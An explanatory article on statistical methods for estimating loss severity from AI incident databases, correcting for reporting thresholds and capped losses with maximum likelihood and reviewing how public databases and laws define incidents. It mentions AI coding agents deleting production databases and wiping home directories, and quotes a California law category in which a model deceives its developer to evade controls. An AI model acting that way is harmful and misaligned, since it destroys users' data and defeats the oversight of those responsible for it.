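# Fitting loss severity distributions to AI incident databases: correcting for reporting thresholds and capped losses

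## Loss data with missing small events and capped large ones

An AI incident database is a catalogue of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Insurers, regulators and researchers want to use these databases to estimate the typical loss from an incident, the average loss, the size of the worst 1% of losses, and the number of incidents per year. But most small incidents are never recorded, and very large ones may be recorded only as "over $1 million" or as the top step of a severity scale, without a specific amount. The average of the recorded losses is therefore not a reliable estimate of the average across all incidents.

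Actuaries face the same two gaps in insurance claims data because policies have deductibles and limits. They almost always fit such data by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed records most probable. The method of winsorized moments is a newer alternative designed to limit the influence of extreme values on the estimates. Both methods require knowing exactly which kind of gap a data set has.

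### Severity, frequency and the log scale

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call loss data, or data on "what goes wrong, why, how often, and at what cost", the foundation of any insurance market. Actuaries call the last two items frequency and severity. Frequency is the number of incidents per period, including unrecorded ones. Severity is the size of the loss from one incident, and the severity distribution is the probability distribution of that size. *Chapter 1 Loss Data and Insurance Activities*, from an open actuarial textbook, points out that an insurer owes the same amount for ten claims of $100 as for one claim of $1,000. Insurers still study frequency and severity separately because the number of claims drives expenses, and deductibles and limits apply to each claim.

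The quantity of interest is the ground-up loss, which is the full loss from an incident before any threshold or cap applies, but data users seldom have it. Poudyal and Brazauskas (2022) note in *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* that complete data are uncommon in claims work, although product design and risk transfer both depend on the ground-up loss.

Losses also vary so widely that ordinary dollar scales are nearly useless. The textbook's running example is a Wisconsin fund that insures the property of towns, schools and other local bodies. In 2010, 403 of its policyholders made at least one claim. The average claim per policyholder had a median of $4,951, a mean of $56,332 and a maximum of $12,922,218. The policyholder with the largest average accounts for 57% of the sum of these averages, and without it the mean would drop to about $24,300. A histogram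 in dollars shows one tall bar at the left and a barely visible one far to the right.

Losses are easier to read on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from $1,000 to $10,000 is as long as the step from $1 million to $10 million (2.30 in natural logarithms, used throughout). *Chapter 1 Loss Data and Insurance Activities* describes using logarithms as generally accepted, especially for graphs.

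### The lognormal distribution

A loss X has a lognormal distribution if ln X has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two parameters fix it: the log-mean μ, which is the mean of ln X, and the log-standard deviation σ, which is the standard deviation of ln X. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the probability that a loss is at most x is

F(x) = Φ((ln x − μ)/σ).

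Three formulas follow, and most of what anyone wants from a severity fit comes out of them:

- median loss = exp(μ)
- mean loss = exp(μ + σ²/2)
- quantile = exp(μ + σz), where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal

A tail quantile is a loss that only a small, stated share of incidents exceed. When that share is 1%, z is 2.326.

If μ = 10 and σ = 2, the median loss is about $22,000, the mean about $163,000 and the 1% tail quantile about $2.3 million. If σ is 2.5 instead, the mean rises to about $501,000 and the tail quantile to about $7.4 million. A modest error in σ can therefore change the mean and the tail quantile by a factor of about three without affecting the median. This causes much of the trouble with capped data, because the capped records carry most of the information about σ at the top end.

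One reason to choose the lognormal over other skewed distributions is that losses often build up by multiplication. The cost of a data-deletion incident might be the number of customers affected times the hours of outage times the cost per customer-hour. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models AI services with capped usage as a form of insurance, names the lognormal as one of two natural choices for the cost of a single event, partly because costs in that setting scale multiplicatively. Poudyal, Zhao and Brazauskas (2022), in *Method of Winsorized Moments for Robust Fitting*, cite work in which the lognormal fitted claim sizes better than the gamma and Weibull distributions, the usual alternatives.

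The lognormal shape is still an assumption, and the Wisconsin figures show how it can fail. The quartiles of the 403 averages are $2,226 and $11,900, which would imply a σ of about 1.24 for a lognormal. With that σ and the observed median, the mean should be around $10,700, but it was five times that. One extreme year at one policyholder is weak evidence against the lognormal, but a curve that fits the middle of the data can clearly miss the top. Some actuaries therefore attach a separate, heavier-tailed curve for large losses.

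### Six incidents and four kinds of gap

The six incidents in this example and their dollar amounts are invented, but the kinds of failure are realistic. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI coding agents deleting production databases and wiping home directories in 2025 and 2026.

- A support chatbot promises a refund its company does not offer: $1,500
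- A coding agent wipes a developer's home directory: $6,000
- An invoicing agent pays a supplier twice: $14,000
- A booking agent cancels a week of appointments at a clinic: $35,000
- A coding agent deletes a small firm's production database: $90,000
- A pricing agent undersells an airline's tickets for a weekend: $2,000,000

Suppose the reporting threshold is $10,000 and the cap is $1,000,000. Incidents with losses below the threshold do not enter the data, and records of losses above the cap give only "at least $1,000,000". Two incidents lie below the threshold and one lies above the cap. The information available to a data user depends on whether and how those three incidents are recorded.

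Truncation means that incidents outside a range are missing from the data and their number is unknown. Censoring means that the data include those incidents but not their exact sizes. Either can happen at the low end (left) or the high end (right), and the table applies each of the four cases separately. A dash means that no entry exists.

| Ground-up loss | Left truncation | Left censoring | Right censoring | Right truncation |
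|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | – | $10,000 or less | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $6,000 | – | $10,000 or less | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 or more | – |
| **Entries: 6** | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **Median: $24,500** | $62,500 | $24,500 | $24,500 | $14,000 |
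| **Mean: $357,750** | $534,750 | $356,500 to $359,833 | at least $191,083 | $29,300 |

Left censoring has almost no effect on the median and mean here. The median does not change, because ranking the losses requires knowing only that two of them are small, and the mean can change by no more than about $3,300 whatever those two amounts are. A reinsurer, which insures insurance companies, has left-censored data when it learns that a claim exists but not the amount, because the claim fell below the level at which the reinsurer's cover starts.

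Left truncation is much worse than that, though the change looks small. The four remaining entries have a median of $62,500, and nothing in them shows that two incidents are missing. A user would also put the frequency at four instead of six.

Right censoring does not change the median, but it makes the calculated mean a lower bound, because the last entry could be $1 million or $500 million and the data would be the same. Right truncation removes that entry, and the mean falls to $29,300, about a twelfth of its true value. *Chapter 5 Modeling Claim Severity*, from the same open textbook, illustrates right truncation with the distances of stars, since a star too far away to observe never enters the sample. In insurance, *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) attributes truncation at the top to policy limits or physical limits, such as the value of a building, and warns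 that an analyst does not always know whether a data set is truncated this way. A physical limit is less of a problem than the limit on observing stars, because no losses are missing if none can exceed the value of the building.

To recover the ground-up distribution, a statistician has to work out how probable each entry was, and the answer differs by case. Let f be the density of the ground-up loss (its relative likelihood at each size), F its cumulative distribution function as above, d the threshold and u the cap.

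| Type of entry | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Exact loss x, nothing missing | f(x) |
| Left-censored at d | F(d) |
| Right-censored at u | 1 − F(u) |
| Exact loss x, left-truncated data | f(x) / (1 − F(d)) |
| Exact loss x, right-truncated data | f(x) / F(u) |

A censored entry contributes the probability that a loss exceeds the limit, since that is all anyone knows about it. Under truncation, only losses above d could be recorded, so each density is divided by the probability of exceeding d to make the probabilities of recordable losses add to one. With μ = 10, σ = 2 and d = $10,000, about 35% of incidents fall below the threshold. The density of each recorded loss is therefore multiplied by 1.53, and every 100 entries imply about 53 missing incidents. This estimate depends entirely on the assumed distribution, whereas if the small losses had been censored, they would appear in the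 database and could be counted.

These cases are easy to confuse. An analyst who deletes every capped entry because it lacks an exact figure converts right censoring into right truncation and discards the information that a very large loss occurred. *Chapter 5 Modeling Claim Severity* does this for one illustration, setting aside 17 of 432 Boston car-injury claims that had hit their policy limits, but restores them when it estimates the full distribution. Only 4% of those claims were capped, but a few capped entries can account for most of the money, as in the six-incident example, where one accounts for 93%.

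Losses can also be censored in the middle of the range. If a record gives only a severity band, such as $10,000 to $100,000, it contributes to the likelihood the probability that a loss falls between the two edges, F(upper edge) − F(lower edge). Banded data matter for AI because some incident collections have no dollar figures. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), for example, uses an export of 1,498 incidents with ordinal severity ratings, which rank harms without assigning them dollar amounts.

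### Deductibles, policy limits and two kinds of claims file

In insurance, the gaps in loss data come from the contract. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. *12.1 Point estimation*, a section of the actuarial textbook *Loss Models*, explains why a deductible truncates the data and a limit censors it. Policyholders don't report losses below the deductible because they know they won't be paid. They do report losses above the limit, but the insurer pays the maximum and has no reason to record how much larger the loss was.

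With a deductible of $10,000 and cover that stops at a loss of $1,000,000, the insurer pays $4,000, $25,000, $80,000 and $990,000 on four of the six incidents. Actuaries call a file of these four amounts payment-per-payment data, because it omits losses that led to no payment. A payment-per-loss file also includes two zeros, one for each loss below the deductible. For a ground-up loss X, deductible d and maximum covered loss u, the payment per payment is min(X, u) − d and is defined only when X exceeds d. The payment per loss is min(X, u) − min(X, d) and is always defined. Many contracts also have coinsurance, under which the insurer pays only a fixed share of the amount, such as 80%. This scales the payments but doesn't cause any more loss data to be missing.

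Adding the deductible back to a payment gives the recorded loss, but the cap on that loss depends on how the policy defines its limit. In the formulas above, u is the largest loss the policy covers, so the largest payment is u − d. Xu and colleagues, who price insurance for losses caused by AI agents, use the other common convention, in which the limit applies to the payment after the deductible is subtracted. With a $10,000 deductible, a $1,000,000 limit would then cap the recorded loss at $1,010,000. The difference between the conventions is trivial in this example but would not be with a $500,000 deductible.

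The form of the data depends largely on who collected it. Poudyal and Brazauskas expect the payment-per-payment form when data come from a third party, such as a data vendor, and the payment-per-loss form when an insurer uses its own files, since it knows how many of its policies produced no claim. That count is imperfect, because a policy without a claim may have had a small loss or none. As an example of an industry-wide collection, they cite ORX, which pools operational losses from financial firms. It accepts only losses above a set threshold, so its data are left-truncated.

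A public AI incident database resembles the payment-per-payment file. It has no zero entries for small failures, such as chatbot errors corrected within ten minutes, and no list of deployed systems from which to count those without incidents. Even the people running a system miss some failures. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent may still appear to be working normally while it produces plausible but wrong output. Developers and deployers keep detailed logs of their own failures, and a log that included the small ones would be closer to payment-per-loss data.

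Unlike an insurance claim under an ordinary deductible, an incident report normally gives the whole loss rather than the excess over a threshold, so the threshold does not need to be added back. The nearest insurance equivalent is the franchise deductible, under which the insurer pays nothing for a loss below the deductible and the full amount of a loss above it.

The usual model for large losses in an incident database is right censoring, in which the event is recorded but only a lower bound on its cost is known. Insurers' AI claims data should show the same pattern, since Trout and colleagues put current policy limits for AI cover in the tens of millions of dollars. But they also note that many AI cases settle out of court, which leaves the public record incomplete. If a settlement keeps a costly incident out of the database entirely, the data are also right-truncated, and adjusting for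 capped losses will not recover that incident.

We therefore treat the loss data as left-truncated and right-censored. In *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Lognormal Insurance Payment Severity Data*, Poudyal (2021) derives his estimators from the log-scale form of this description, a normal distribution with all values below t = ln d removed and all values above T = ln u recorded as T. For the thresholds used here, t is 9.21 and T is 13.82. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, the median recorded loss would be about $54,000, against a true median of $22,000, and collecting more incidents in the same way would not reduce the gap.

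Both gaps together reduce the six incidents to four entries: $14,000, $35,000, $90,000 and "$1,000,000 or more". A naive fit treats thresholded and capped records as complete data, so it would take the last entry as exactly $1,000,000 and estimate a log-mean of 11.31 and a log-standard deviation of 1.59. The six full losses give 10.32 and 2.27. The naive fit therefore overstates the median loss, at about $81,000 instead of $30,000, and understates the 1% tail quantile, at $3.3 million instead of $6.0 million. It also misses a third of the incidents. These six losses are made up, so they don't show how large the errors are in practice. How much do estimates of the typical loss, the mean loss, the extreme loss and the number of incidents change once a fit allows for the threshold and the cap?

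## What AI incident databases omit, band and cap

How to correct a severity distribution depends first on where the reporting threshold and the loss cap lie. An analyst can read both in dollars from an insurance contract, but usually has to infer them for an AI incident database from its entry rules, its severity scale and the way records arrive.

### Who reports, and what counts as an incident

Most public data on AI incidents come from three collections: the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC's repository of "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues pooled all three in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), merged the duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor alone.

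The MIT AI Incident Tracker is often listed beside these three, but it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from that database. Any incident missing from the database is therefore missing from the Tracker too.

The definitions below come mainly from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how databases and laws define incidents.

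| Collection | Who supplies the records | What qualifies | How it records loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and experts submit reports, which editors review | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | Harm levels and yes/no questions |
| OECD monitor | Software groups news stories into events | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a rights violation, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No separate dollar field apparent |
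| AIAAIC | The public submits reports, which curators select | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | No separate dollar field apparent |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Nobody; it reuses the AI Incident Database | Anything in the AI Incident Database | Severity levels for each type of harm |

Two of these definitions include near misses, while the OECD classifies events that only might have caused harm separately as "hazards". A near miss has a loss of zero, or close to it. Zeros in an insurer's payment-per-loss file come from ordinary small losses, but people record near misses because the loss could have been large.

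None of the definitions sets a minimum loss. Incidents enter the data mostly through publicity, since the records come from news stories or from people who read them. Companies seldom report their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving firms that file reports with the US securities regulator and found that the firms had reported fewer than 2% of them. A chatbot's promise of a $1,500 refund can become news, while a company that loses $300,000 to a faulty invoicing agent may tell nobody. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), databases built on news tend to over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. Any single dollar threshold in a fit is therefore the analyst's assumption. A later section covers models in which the probability of reporting rises gradually with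 the size of the loss.

Self-driving cars offer a rare check on how much is missing, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than four incidents. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant match. The database evidently did not catch a steady fraction of collisions, so an analyst cannot correct its counts by multiplying them by a constant. Part of the mismatch comes from scope, though, since the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision.

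Even the number of entries is hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database records an ongoing episode, with any lawsuits that follow, as one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them in a few composite entries, one of which rested on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Treating a composite entry as one very large loss or as thousands of small ones changes both the frequency and the severity in the fitted model. An insurance policy has wording to settle which to use, but the databases have only an editorial convention.

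Some of the underlying stories include dollar figures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, cites a financial scam that used AI to take $25.6 million. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives financial loss as its example of a quantifiable harm. But someone has to find the figure in the text of each report. An older set of labels in the AI Incident Database defines severity only in words. "Negligible" means "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied". "Severe" covers cases in which a few people were gravely injured or killed, as well as cases in which they almost were.

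### The Tracker's severity scale

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closest to a usable measure of loss. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes its original method. A language model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. In a second call, the model rates each type of harm from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The ten original types of harm come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

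Each type has five levels. The research group MIT FutureTech published numerical criteria for these levels in a survey of experts, which used a scale based on the same work by CSET and Mylius. The Tracker's current cut-offs may differ in detail.

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | None, or minor injuries | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
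| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion and above | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

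Property damage has the same dollar bands as financial loss. The other types mostly use descriptions, such as "widespread ecosystem collapse", and occasionally the number of people affected. Mylius does not claim that a level 3 in one column is as bad as a level 3 in another. No level on the financial scale covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Levels 2, 3 and 4 each span a factor of 100 in dollars, but even bands this wide would carry information about the spread of losses if incidents were rated correctly and level 1 really meant a loss between zero and $10,000. If losses were lognormal with μ = 10 and σ = 2, then out of 1,000 incidents about 346 would fall in level 1, 625 in level 2 and 28 in level 3, with probably none above. With σ = 2.5, level 3 would hold about 63.

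The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that level 1, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* describes in detail an export of June 10, 2026, in which each of 1,498 incidents is rated for ten types of harm along three pathways: direct harm, indirect harm that follows from it, and harm inferred from the description of the incident. There are 44,940 ratings in all. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are at level 1. Some of them presumably cost a few thousand dollars, and many must be things like deepfakes or biased search results that cost nobody any money directly. A lognormal distribution has no zeros, so an analyst who treats all 1,166 as small losses will badly underestimate the typical loss. It is safer to drop level 1 and treat the remaining data as left-truncated at $10,000, although the analyst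 then no longer knows how many small losses there were.

The ratings at the top of the scale also look odd. Ten incidents have a direct financial rating of 5, which on the published bands would mean at least $1 trillion in total losses. That is very hard to believe. Perhaps the model counted falls in share prices or potential losses, or made mistakes. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that around 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's, with the errors more common in the types of harm that lack numbers. On the financial scale, one level is typically a factor of 100. Because high losses are rare, misrating a small share of lower-level incidents can greatly inflate the count at higher levels. In the example with σ = 2, wrongly promoting 2% of level 2 incidents would add 12 or 13 to the 28 that belong in level 3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative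 now describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts, so how much confidence this gives in the ratings depends on how closely experts agree with each other.

### What two studies did with the ratings

Abraham and colleagues used severity ratings for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. They counted 33 negligible incidents, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% were in the lowest two levels. These ratings record an incident's overall impact on national security, so they don't show that losses from self-driving cars are nearly always small. The three substantial incidents were a case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016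 nor the fatal Uber crash of 2018 is among them, although a single death would reach level 3 on the physical-harm scale. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are a poor proxy for severity.

The share of total severity that comes from the three substantial incidents also depends heavily on how the levels are turned into numbers. To compute a severity-weighted trend, the study gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50, which makes the three incidents 17% of the total. If the ratings were instead financial, with each minor loss at $100,000 and each substantial one at $10 million (the middle of their bands on a log scale), the three incidents would account for about 88% of the total loss.

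*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* avoids such weights and uses only the order of the levels. Its main tool is the Gini index, often used to measure income inequality, which is zero when everyone has an equal share and rises as the shares become more unequal. For each type of harm, the study counts the incidents at each of the five levels on each of the three pathways and measures how unevenly those counts are spread across the levels. The index is highest for environmental harm (0.461) and lowest for malicious content (0.359), with financial harm in between (0.391).

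Environmental harm has the highest index in the study because practically all its ratings are at the bottom of the scale. If every incident had the same level on all three pathways, the study's formula would give 0.462, almost exactly the figure for environmental harm, and an earlier summary by the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported only one incident with a direct environmental rating above negligible. The study cautions that a higher index does not indicate greater severity, but it also suggests that the top-ranked categories may deserve closer attention when people set priorities, which is hard to reconcile with how the index is produced. An insurer would want the Gini index of the losses themselves, which counts of incidents per level cannot replace. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, that index is 0.84.

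### Reporting rules with stated thresholds

A law that required reports of incidents above a fixed loss would give analysts a known threshold. Most existing rules either set no such threshold or set it so high that almost no incidents qualify.

Of the AI incident sources, crash reports for automated vehicles include the least severe events. In the United States, companies file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its Standing General Order. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such crashes with those of human drivers. Under its coding instructions, coders judge whether a crash was serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police, and they ignore the fact that a company filed a report. The order therefore evidently covers crashes that human drivers would never have reported. However, many narratives contain only a stock phrase such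 as "both vehicles sustained damage", which the instructions treat as proof only of contact. Towing is also weak evidence of severity, because operators may have an automated car towed after a sensor fault or as a matter of policy. The data may therefore cover small crashes well but provide very little information for fitting a severity distribution.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". According to Sidhu and colleagues (July 2026), these include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The rule sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property, so two companies with identical $200,000 losses could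 reasonably differ on whether to report them.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, sets numerical thresholds for harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives them as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These apply to only one of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident", harm from a catastrophic risk. Two others involve death or bodily injury after someone obtains or alters a model's weights or after developers lose control of a model. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, requires no harm. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition for a law that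 takes effect in 2027.

A billion-dollar threshold is useless for estimating ordinary losses. With μ = 10, about one incident in 24 million would exceed it if σ = 2, and about one in 110,000 if σ = 2.5, so even the share of missing incidents would be a guess. Gomez and colleagues contrast this threshold with the EU's rule for technology failures at financial firms, known as DORA, whose criteria include a financial impact above €100,000. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, about 22% of incidents would exceed $100,000, which leaves enough of the distribution to fit. But DORA's criteria also include the number of clients affected and the length of the outage, so its data probably wouldn't have a clean cutoff at one amount either.

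DORA also requires firms to count related incidents with the same root cause together. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has a working provision for this, and AI systems can repeat a small harm very quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. If each image counts as a separate incident, a reporting threshold could exclude all of them.

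*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025 and calls such figures severe underestimates, partly because of high statutory thresholds. The databases do undercount incidents, but those thresholds can't explain much of the undercount because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the EU has no mandate to publish its serious-incident reports and SB 53 requires no public disclosure. Lowering the legal threshold would change the public databases little unless governments also released the reports.

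### Three different caps

At the upper end of the data, "cap" can refer to three things, which affect a fit differently. The invented airline whose pricing agent cost it $2,000,000 is again the example.

In a database with a top category of "$1 million or more", the airline's loss would be right-censored. The Tracker's open-ended financial category starts at $100 billion, so actual losses will hardly ever reach it. The width of the Tracker's lower bands creates much more uncertainty than its cap.

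A legal or contractual ceiling limits what one party pays, but the total loss can exceed it. Suppose the airline's contract limits the software vendor's liability to $120,000. The vendor pays that amount and the airline bears the other $1,880,000. A record based on the vendor's payment would show a loss of exactly $120,000, with no sign that the full loss was larger, and the mean of the six example incidents would fall from $357,750 to about $44,400. Someone who knew the ceiling could treat the entry as right-censored at $120,000. But ceilings vary between contracts, so the affected entries wouldn't cluster at a single amount that would reveal the cap. A record based on the airline's accounts would have no cap, so it matters whose loss each figure measures.

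Confidential settlements can keep the airline's loss out of the data altogether, which is right truncation. The standard formula for right truncation doesn't fit settlements well, because it assumes that every loss above some amount is missing and every loss below it is present. The press reports some large losses before they are settled, which leaves an incident in the database without an amount, and many small disputes also settle confidentially. If secrecy becomes more likely as losses grow, the missing share rises gradually with loss size, so no single cut-off describes it.

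### Fits in dollars

It is unclear whether anyone has fitted a severity distribution in dollars to an AI incident database. Mengesha and colleagues use a similar form of distribution. They model the total harm in a year as lognormal and, where a database supplies a minimum, truncate the distribution below it. But they count harmful events instead of money, and their distribution represents an analyst's uncertainty about one annual total. If the analyst believes with 95% probability that the total is within a factor of ten of the best guess, the log-standard deviation is 1.17, but this does not measure how much losses vary from one incident to the next.

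To fit a severity distribution in dollars, an analyst would have to either collect amounts case by case from news stories and court filings, or use the Tracker's financial bands from level 2 upwards and accept the rating errors. Either way, the threshold would be partly a matter of judgement, and the records would mix exact amounts with ranges and minimums.

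## Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood can use exact amounts, ranges and minimums in a single fit, even when the records come from sources with different reporting thresholds. For a given μ and σ, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the records to get the likelihood. The fitted values are the μ and σ that make the likelihood largest.

### The likelihood, record by record

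Exact, capped and banded losses contribute the same terms as before, each now divided by 1 − F(d) because the source records only losses above its threshold d:

- exact loss x: f(x) / (1 − F(d))
- loss of at least u: (1 − F(u)) / (1 − F(d))
- loss between a and b: (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(d))

The first two expressions match the density that Poudyal and Brazauskas derive for insurance payments with a deductible and a limit. Their paper uses one deductible and one limit throughout, but the method also works when each record has its own d and u. For a source with no threshold, the divisor is 1.

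Suppose four of the invented incidents come from four sources. A news-based database with a threshold of $10,000 lists the invoicing agent's double payment as a $14,000 loss. The clinic's own log, which starts at $1,000, lists the cancelled appointments at $35,000. A third source, also with a $10,000 threshold, gives only a range for the loss from the deleted database, $10,000 to $1 million. An insurer's file of losses above $100,000 shows that the airline's software vendor paid its contractual maximum of $120,000, so the full loss was at least that much.

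| Record | Threshold | Contribution | Value if μ = 10, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $10,000 | f(14,000) / (1 − F(10,000)) | 0.298 |
| $35,000 | $1,000 | f(35,000) / (1 − F(1,000)) | 0.207 |
| $10,000 to $1 million | $10,000 | (F(1,000,000) − F(10,000)) / (1 − F(10,000)) | 0.957 |
| $120,000 or more | $100,000 | (1 − F(120,000)) / (1 − F(100,000)) | 0.883 |

The values for the two exact losses are densities on the log scale. Switching from dollars to logs multiplies the likelihood by a constant, which doesn't affect the estimates.

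Because products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, software adds logarithms instead. The four logarithms here sum to −2.96. With μ = 11 and the same σ they sum to −3.49, so these records favour μ = 10 over μ = 11. Written out for the lognormal, with φ for the standard normal density, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(μ, σ) = Σ over exact losses of [ln φ((ln x − μ)/σ) − ln σ]
 + Σ over capped losses of ln[1 − Φ((ln u − μ)/σ)]
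 + Σ over banded losses of ln[Φ((ln b − μ)/σ) − Φ((ln a − μ)/σ)]
 − Σ over all records of ln[1 − Φ((ln d − μ)/σ)].

The last line corrects for the threshold. Without it, the fit would treat the missing small incidents as if they had never happened.

An incident of unknown cost counts towards frequency but has no effect on the severity fit. If a database's threshold is $10,000 and an entry gives no amount, we know only that the loss exceeded $10,000. The entry therefore contributes (1 − F(10,000)) / (1 − F(10,000)) to the likelihood. This ratio is 1 whatever μ and σ are. A record whose cap equals its threshold also contributes 1.

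Banks have long had to combine sources like this, because many supplement their own records of operational losses (such as those from fraud or failed systems) with industry data. Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2018), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, say that when the two thresholds differ, a bank may need to apply the higher one to all the data. This is simple and protects against a lower threshold that the source didn't really enforce. But it can discard much of the data, whereas using each record's own threshold keeps every record. If μ = 10 and σ = 2, raising the threshold from $10,000 to $100,000 discards about two-thirds of the records.

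Both approaches assume that the sources sample the same severity distribution. A file of claims from large companies and a database of chatbot mishaps probably don't, and changing the thresholds won't fix that. Hadley and colleagues advise filtering outside data for size and scope before using it. If two databases cover the same incidents, one with a $10,000 threshold and the other with a $100,000 threshold, the first should already contain every loss above $10,000. The merged set then has a threshold of $10,000 throughout, even for records taken from the second.

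### The two equations and how software solves them

The derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to μ and σ are both zero at its peak, which gives two equations. Poudyal and colleagues write them out for a single threshold and cap. In their simplest form, the equations require two averages to be the same for the recorded losses and the fitted curve.

Let h(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), γ = (ln d − μ)/σ and ξ = (ln u − μ)/σ. Under the fitted curve, the log-losses above the threshold have a mean of μ + σh(γ), and those above the cap have a mean of μ + σh(ξ). With n records, of which m are capped, the equations are

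Σ over exact losses of ln x + m[μ + σh(ξ)] = n[μ + σh(γ)]

Σ over exact losses of (ln x − μ)² + mσ²[1 + ξh(ξ)] = nσ²[1 + γh(γ)].

The left side of the first equation adds up the log-losses, replacing each capped loss with the average log-loss the curve predicts above the cap. The right side is the total the curve predicts for n losses above the threshold. The second equation does the same for the squared distances of the log-losses from μ. A naive fit treats each capped loss as equal to the cap and ignores the threshold on the right side.

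Since μ and σ also appear inside h, the equations can't be solved for them directly, and software has to search. It usually starts from the naive estimates, measures how steeply the log-likelihood rises in each direction, steps uphill and repeats until the steps become negligible. It helps to search over ln σ, so that σ can't become negative, and to start from several points. Ready-made tools exist for the simpler cases. For example, the R package *TruncExpFam* (Holst and Leoncio, 2025) estimates the parameters of the original distribution from a truncated sample. For a mixture of exact, capped and banded records, an analyst can code the log-likelihood above in a few lines and pass it to a general-purpose optimiser.

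*Algorithm for the maximum likelihood estimation of the parameters* (Pueyo, 2014) gives a procedure for truncated data without capped records. At each step, the procedure computes the mean and mean square expected under the current parameters, compares them with the sample's, and adjusts the parameters by a fraction of the difference. Pueyo generally uses 0.33, because larger fractions converge faster but are more likely to fail.

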